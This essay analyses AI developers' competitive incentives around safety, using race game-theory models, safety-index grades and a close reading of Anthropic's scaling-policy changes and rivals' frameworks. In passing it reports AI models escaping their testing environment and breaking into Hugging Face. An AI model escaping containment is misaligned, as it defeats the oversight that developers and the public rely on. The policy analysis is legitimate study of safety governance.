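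Some companies have more legal freedom to spend money on other people's safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That duty does not set a minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, perhaps because it wants to sound like a normal business.

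### Can outsiders tell who bears the cost?

A law that rewarded careful developers would need a way to identify them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of developers. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They worked from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

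Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Although the panel ranked Anthropic first, it also criticised the company for "questionable military engagements".

The AI Safety Index grades measure companies' practices and openness, not what safety work costs them. None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety or how much revenue it gives up. Ten concern information sharing, including one for whether the company took part in the institute's survey. Publishing a model's standing instructions earns credit and costs almost nothing, while a company that spent heavily on security without disclosing it might score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety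 Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

The grades also go out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's first place in risk assessment does not reflect the July escape in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The institute openly intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. That is a reasonable aim for a campaign group, but it does not justify basing legal duties on the grades.

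Broken or weakened promises are more revealing in one respect, because a company has little reason to abandon a promise that places no burden on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* found that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

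ARI wants binding federal standards, so it has an interest in this finding. A developer may also revise a promise because it has learned that the original test was poor. But if even the company with the highest grade has retreated, "safety-minded" describes what a company did at a particular time and under particular competitive pressure, rather than a fixed type of company.

Records that are hard to fake would be better evidence. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to autonomous AI research in each of four categories. Most of this would stay confidential, but the public would get summaries for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. Regulators could add dated records of when a model was ready and when it was released. A developer could still relabel ordinary product testing as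 safety work, so someone would have to inspect a sample.

### How large the handicap is

The claim that safety work puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage does not hold for reliability training and is now weak for filters. It was much stronger when filters added 23.7% overhead. At 1%, a developer could absorb the cost or raise its prices by 1%, and few customers would notice.

Safety research that takes chips away from training costs more, but less than one might expect. Suppose a developer gives up 10% of its training compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so the developer can make up for the missing compute in the time it takes efficiency to rise by a factor of 1/0.9:

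6^t = 1/0.9, so t ≈ 0.059 years, or about three weeks

The developer stays three weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and the gap does not grow unless the smaller budget also slows its discovery of better methods.

A gap that small would be hard to detect given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's capability scores. The safety rankings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The three companies with the highest grades are also leaders in capability, so being careful has not stopped them from leading. But they may be able to do more safety work because they were already ahead.

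The argument that safety work handicaps a developer is most convincing when the work delays a release. A developer with a three-month lead can wait two months and still be first, but one with a two-week lead would end up more than six weeks behind. The leader can also change quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation and then, according to Mowshowitz, struggled against it in the third quarter of the same year. A company in that position could easily decide to add a 1% filter, but would have good reason to hesitate over a 90-day pause.

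## Game-theory models of a race between developers

How much a developer loses by being careful depends on what its rivals choose. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. In a model, each developer has a few options, and every outcome has a numerical payoff. A model can show what would have to be true for AI companies to be in a destructive race, and how a rule would then change their choices. It can't prove that they are in one, because the payoffs are mostly guesses.

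### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as a dominant share of the market. Each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice.

- If both choose the same, each has an even chance of winning.
- A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time.
- A careful winner never causes a disaster. A fast winner causes one 20% of the time, which destroys the prize and costs each developer 50.

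If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50.

If only one developer is fast, it wins without a disaster 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a disaster happens 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Its expected payoff is 0.64 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 56. The careful developer wins 20% of the time but also suffers if there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 12.

If both developers move fast, each wins safely 40% of the time and the risk of disaster is 20%. Each has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 30.

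| One developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 12 |
| It is fast | 56 | 30 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast and get 30 each, though each would have got 50 if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, and the only one here is for both developers to be fast.

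Now raise each developer's loss in a disaster from 50 to 100.

| One developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 4 |
| It is fast | 48 | 20 |

A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but still does better by being fast if its rival is fast. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the careful one. They may still end up in the fast one, because a developer loses so much by being careful alone. A developer should be careful only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will be too.

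With these odds, the game changes from one type to the other when the loss reaches 87.5. Above 500, a developer is better off being careful whatever its rival does. Liability law could raise the loss, but only up to the value of the developer's assets. The tables don't include harm to the public, so even a disaster that caused a loss of 10,000 to everyone else wouldn't change the developers' choices.

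The advantage of speed matters just as much. If the loss is again 50 but a fast developer beats a careful one 70% of the time instead of 80%, the fast developer's payoff against a careful rival falls to 49, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Many real contests may be closer to this case if safety work sets a developer back by only a few weeks.

### What a fine or a one-sided rule does

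In the first game, a developer gains 6 by going fast when its rival is careful, so a fine above 6 makes mutual care stable. It doesn't guarantee mutual care, because a developer that expects its rival to go fast gains 18, before the fine, by going fast too. A fine above 18 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

These figures assume that regulators catch every violation. If they catch half, the second threshold rises to 36. The fine needed also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is $10 billion, a fine of 18 is $1.8 billion, and a fine of $10 million would not change anyone's decision.

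A rule that binds only one developer reduces the risk of disaster much less, from 20% to 16%, because the other developer stays fast. It also cuts the restrained developer's chance of winning from 50% to 20% and its payoff from 30 to 12, and most of the market moves to the developer that the rule doesn't cover.

A rule that both developers obey removes the risk in this game and raises each one's payoff from 30 to 50. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law requiring precautions that it would not take alone. Lobbying for such a law is weak evidence that the company cares about the public, though it is not evidence of indifference.

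### Which of the two games fits AI?

Several writers think the assurance game is the better description. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that countries racing to build superintelligence would each prefer mutual restraint to winning such a dangerous race, so the difficulty is trusting one another to hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis long ago analysed arms build-ups using both models.

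*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, calculates where one game turns into the other. In its version, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gains anything. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss in a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner's system causes one. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

q > W / (W + D).

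If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on how much a developer dreads losing, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has also stopped. But before stopping, a developer that dreads losing will need more assurance that its rival will stop too.

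The formula is sound, but it depends on how the developer itself values a catastrophe. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing may value winning quickly enormously. Estimates of the risk also vary, possibly enough that the leaders are playing different games. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is not zero.

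### More developers and more information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

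Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But each of the n teams was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and it now does so with a more dangerous system. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n).

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Teams are safer when capability matters more than cutting corners (a high µ). The following table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

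| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would otherwise lack. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. But if µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

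Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms by a different argument. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. The same can happen in the two-developer game. If each developer loses 300 in a disaster, each loses 20 on average when both race, but would lose 28 if it alone were careful.

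One remedy in this analysis is consolidation, which can improve welfare under some conditions. Before adopting it, a regulator would need to consider how a smaller number of companies would use their market power.

### How much one developer can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects. It models three developers from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, based on a published scenario, that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

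When one of three developers waits an extra month, it gives up some profit and some of its chance of winning the commercial prize. The delay reduces the danger to everyone, but the developer counts only its own third of that benefit. With Gan's numbers, it will wait only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule sets the pace for all three developers, a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

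When the developers race, they put half their compute into capability research. Under the common rule they put in 0.06%, the period lengthens to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one developer adopts that pace, its rivals reduce their share to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves about 27% of the common rule's benefit, compared with 20% in the two-developer game.

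These results shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their compute on research, so the race is partly an assumption of the model. The model also leaves out revenue from customers before the end of the period. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, no contest strength leads developers to spend half their compute on research.

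The common rule in this model is also much stronger than anything in force, because it limits the speed of research. Gan tests a weaker policy that raises the share of compute every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The developers respond by shifting compute from customers to faster research, so the risk falls only to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the voluntary audits six companies accepted in September 2026 will not slow the race, though they could still make it somewhat safer.

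A requirement can also shift safety work between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells an AI model to firms that build products on it. The firms do less safety work when the provider does more. Suppose the firms want 10 units of safety work in total and the provider supplies 6. A rule that makes the provider supply 8 may lead the firms to cut their share from 4 to 2.

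### When developers disagree about the danger

The two-developer game assumes that both believe a fast winner causes a disaster 20% of the time. When a disaster costs 100, two developers with that belief could both stay careful in equilibrium, but the equilibrium fails if just one of them thinks the figure is 5%. That developer expects 72 from racing a careful rival and 50 from being careful, so it races. The other developer knows this and races too.

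Disagreement also raises the fine that a regulator needs. When a disaster costs 50, a fine above 18 is enough to make the worried developer careful in every case, but the optimistic one needs a fine above 27. One developer can therefore obey a rule that the other breaks because they read the evidence differently, even if they care equally about safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that helping the more worried developer win can backfire. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Some face a "safety tax", meaning that an aligned system costs more to deploy than an equally capable unaligned one.

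In one model, a developer is more safety-conscious if it believes safety is more expensive. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise its more worried rival. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried often makes the outcome less safe. If safety-consciousness instead means having more to lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because the cautious one won't compromise as much on safety to keep up.

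A very large subsidy can put one developer so far ahead that nobody else can compete, and the winner then has no reason to hurry. That would be a drastic policy, and it works in the model partly because the prize is fixed and the winner gains nothing by winning sooner. Most of these results come from testing many sets of numbers on a computer, so there may be exceptions.

Changing the price of compute for everyone can also raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much better performance undermines safety. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, but better performance also makes safety harder to achieve. If doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster to a quarter, doubling the compute spent on both lowers those odds by about 29%, so a higher price for compute helps. But if doubling performance cuts the odds by only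 about 29%, doubling the compute spent on both raises them by 19%, and a higher price does harm.

The case for regulation also depends on who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk. A large enough risk should deter them without any law, and a small one may be worth taking for faster progress. The case for a rule is strongest at intermediate levels of risk, where developers take a risk that isn't worthwhile in itself only to stop a rival from winning. Jensen and colleagues describe later work by Han and colleagues, which found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can both reduce risk, though only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation.

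### When developers meet again

AI companies release models repeatedly, so a developer that cuts corners on one release may face a response on the next. Suppose the first game repeats, a disaster doesn't end the series, and each developer stays careful until its rival races, then races forever. Compared with mutual care, a developer that races first gains 6 once and loses 20 in every later round. Mutual care is stable if each developer values a payoff in the next round at 23% or more of the same payoff now. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, the threshold rises to 48%.

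*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race in continuous time. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above the threshold. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can pace themselves, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are stable.

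In one intermediate example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing, but that difference is enough to make it race. Both would be better off if the leader slowed down and the rival responded by slowing down too.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that develops models internally and reveals them only at release can cheat and build a lead before anyone reacts. For intermediate risks, pacing may survive only if others can react quickly. One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could report on internal progress sooner.

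The two models give different results on whether information is dangerous because they give developers different opportunities. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team makes one choice, and learning that a rival is close can only make it hurry. In a repeated game, it can also use that information to reward restraint. Publishing research findings, as opposed to revealing how close a team is, has another effect. In Gan's model, developers slow to the common-rule pace if they immediately share every discovery, because none of them can get ahead. Real companies would withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would get the rest.

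In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop for good and would each like to stop if the other does. When news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. Transparency that spreads the news faster usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can also encourage each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

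### When second place is worth something

In the first game, the winner takes everything. In a variant, the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, but both get nothing if there is a disaster. A fast developer facing a careful rival can then expect about 43, so it does better to be careful. With the other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the winner takes more than about 86% of the prize.

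AI companies may not face such an extreme contest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so being second is sometimes an advantage. They also call the case for a definite finish line speculative. Companies may instead compete to stay ahead indefinitely, which would leave some pressure to hurry but also give them time to respond to one another.

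The chance of catastrophe in Gan's model depends heavily on how much speed affects who wins. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 2.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 49% if the contest is half as sensitive to speed and rises to 81% if it is twice as sensitive. This sensitivity affects the results more than most of the mathematics does, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it for the AI industry.

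Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose by cooperating if others don't, little to gain by cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Law can change several of these at once. Askell and colleagues also note that drug companies want to reach the market early, yet safety in that industry has not collapsed. They think the most likely reasons are regulation, liability and market pressure.

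### Can talk of a race create one?

Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. This is a serious worry in the assurance game, where a developer that is 95% sure its rival will be careful should be careful too, but one that is only 80% sure should race. A few confident speeches about an unavoidable race could lower a developer's confidence enough to cause one. In the prisoner's dilemma, such talk makes no difference, because a developer races whatever it expects its rival to do.

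*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a policy meant to secure a lead can help create the competition.

A little experimental evidence suggests that expectations matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices; early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of such a race: a safe move advances a company by 1 and has a cost, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and adds to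 its own risk of a setback. Language models followed more extreme strategies than people did when they played, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for executives.

Players in these experiments risked their own position, not the public's safety, and none had a board, a regulator or computing contracts worth several billion dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that real companies investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages", and that there is limited evidence on whether the safety measures several developers have adopted voluntarily will work in the long term.

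## Holding back alone, and promises that depend on rivals

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, its promises to delay a model have depended on how its rivals are doing. The change is a clear public case of a developer deciding that it would lose too much by being careful alone. Yet two developers, including Anthropic, have since held back without waiting for anyone else.

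### From a promise to pause to version 3.4

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first AI company to produce such a safety framework. Eleven others had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analysis by Williams and Freund. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks.

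Anthropic's policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The promise had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help to stop. The much looser October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was therefore conditional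 in principle. But many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

One of the thresholds covered models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. On 24 February, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise to pause.

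The change understandably looked like moving the line as the models approached it, but Anthropic also had a better reason for it. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. A capability trigger in law creates the same incentive.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 narrowed the definition of the most serious biological and chemical threat. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

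### What Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do

Anthropic's current policy has two lists of safety measures. The first contains measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks these would keep catastrophic risk low, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic's own promises nearly match the industry recommendation for models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company promises to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now, and expects them to satisfy the recommendation.

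The lists differ for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model protect it against theft by the most capable governments, and stop even the developer's own chief executive from getting round the rules on how the model is used. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, detailed logs of its development work, tests of the model's behaviour, and a public report with outside review. It does not include a commitment to protect the model's weights from theft by those governments.

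Mutual restraint would also make some of these precautions cheaper. A company acting alone has to defend its weights against all its rivals as well as criminals and spies. Under the recommendations, developers in a credible common safety regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The policy allows Anthropic to go ahead with a model even when it thinks the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, on the grounds that its own model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies on this "marginal risk" argument, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When the argument is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term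 Benefit Trust must approve the report.

These checks are useful, but the argument still has a weakness, because every developer can make it. Suppose the public would accept a 5% chance of disaster, and each of five developers releases a model that adds about two percentage points. Each reasons that the other four will go ahead anyway. The total risk comes to roughly 10%, although nobody ever decided that 10% was acceptable.

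### Appendix A, clause by clause

The promises that depend on rivals are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". There are three:

- **The lead clause.** It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and release until it does. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
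- **The matching clause.** It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can.
- **The upgrade clause.** It applies if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

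A model counts as "highly capable" only if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better methods and more compute normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be about 81-fold. Version 3.4 also clarified, after the question came up internally, that a model doesn't count if automation speeds up research but other sources of progress decline enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

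A model could therefore help experts design a new pandemic virus without being highly capable in this sense. Anthropic's company plans would still require filters and security for such a model, but neither the lead clause nor the matching clause would apply.

The delay required by the lead clause can also end before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs two months to make its safety case. It delays for two months and releases a safer model. If it needs five months, it only has to wait until its lead is gone, and may then go ahead with the work unfinished.

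The matching clause is also fragile because one careless competitor can stop it from applying. Suppose five rivals are near the threshold and each independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five have them is only 59%, and even then Anthropic would need strong evidence that they do.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It is well ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can show the risk is contained, or its lead is gone |
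| Every developer at that level has strong safeguards | To match them, and delay until it can |
| It is level with one careful rival and one careless rival | Nothing about delay |
| Nobody has a highly capable model yet | To copy better safeguards at similar cost, without a duty to delay |

The appendix omits the situation in which a race would be most dangerous, when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. This leaves Anthropic free to be careful, but competitors cannot rely on it to pause.

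### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause that depends on rivals but works in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may reduce them if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

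OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's old escape clause because it depends on what a rival has done, not on what a rival may be about to do. But the requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival can be easy to meet. If a rival's filters stop 40% of attacks, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95% to stopping 41% and still meet it. Whether that change was allowed would then depend entirely on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

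Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least specific of the three and doesn't set out tests like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version, the company describes some measures as recommendations for the industry, because they do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. It adds that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

The starting point matters because companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic's old policy, like OpenAI's clause, required a developer that could not tell what its rivals were doing to keep its safeguards. Appendix A does not require a developer in that position to add any.

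### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justified the change with an argument about collective action. It said that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, and that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

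How much the total risk depends on other developers varies with the type of danger. If a rival already sells an equally capable model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, withholding a second model prevents very little. But with accidents, each developer's systems add their own risk. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of losing control of a model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster a year is 9.6%, which falls to 7.8% if one developer stops. This modest improvement would last unless rivals responded by speeding up or cutting corners.

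A pause lets the least careful developers take the lead only if they are the closest competitors, and in mid-2026 they were not. A short pause by Anthropic would most likely have let OpenAI or Google DeepMind take the lead, and the Future of Life Institute ranked those two next after Anthropic on safety. During a two-year pause, however, almost anyone with enough chips could catch up.

How much research a developer loses by holding back depends on what it stops doing. If it only postpones a release, its researchers can keep studying the finished model, and it mainly loses revenue. If it stops training, its researchers will eventually be studying systems less capable than the ones that worry people.

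Influence is harder to judge, and some of the evidence against Anthropic's argument comes from its chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If he is right, a developer can gain influence through restraint as well as lose it by falling behind.

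The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the company making it is one of the careful ones. Executives at all five leading developers could sincerely believe this of their own company, and each company would then keep going to stop the other four from setting the pace.

The argument is strong against an open-ended promise to stop but weak against a delay of a few weeks, and it has no force against safeguards that don't slow a company down. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve each release above a certain capability. None of these depends much on what competitors do.

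### Two companies that held back anyway

Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of a situation it feared. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", and the sentence saying so was still there in July.

Since then, two leading developers have held back on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its testing environment. Despite the pause, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the idle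 chips to serve customers.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, postponing the general release of new frontier models for six weeks because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. It also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress. The company will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

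The two cases count against the idea that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. They also suggest that incidents and nervous employees can push a company towards restraint. Siddiqui mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers that preceded OpenAI's discussions about slowing down. But neither case shows that a developer can stop for a year. Anthropic's delay is short and mostly affects release, and Amodei says in the same essay that stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

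It is harder to say whether the situation Anthropic feared has now arisen. Rivals can release models while Anthropic waits, but that would count only if those rivals had weak safeguards.

### Critics and defenders of the new policy

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, since a company that gives up billions in revenue probably believes the danger is real. A report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

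They became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the escape clause, which would have rewarded the company for finding that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because it did not weaken any existing safeguard. They still object that the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

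That defence is mostly right about honesty, since a promise that nobody expects a company to keep does little good. It is less convincing about the promise Anthropic made instead, because the company could have kept a stricter default and still been open about its exceptions. OpenAI's clause shows roughly how. The prediction that Anthropic would not pause also looks a little too pessimistic after the November pause, though that pause was much smaller than the old policy might have required.

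They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign for rules to solve it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had said that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Amodei partly answers the critics in his November essay by calling for legislation on risk assessment, audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

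Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race towards better safety, and that it draws its competitors into both. This would be worthwhile only if the winning safety standard were high enough, and he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. If so, being first improves safety less than Anthropic's strategy assumes, and it still speeds up everyone else. This is a serious problem for the company. Amodei acknowledges the tension, but his evidence that the strategy has worked is mostly Anthropic's own account of its record.

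### What makes a conditional promise work

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a safety measure only if relevant rivals take it too. Such promises could be enough to prevent a race in models where each developer would be careful if it trusted the others to be. To work, they must meet four conditions.

Rivals must be able to see whether the condition has been met. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes a June blog post in which Anthropic conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly carried on might take the lead. A release date is easy to observe, but Appendix A depends on observing a competitor's safety argument for a model it has not announced, which is nearly impossible.

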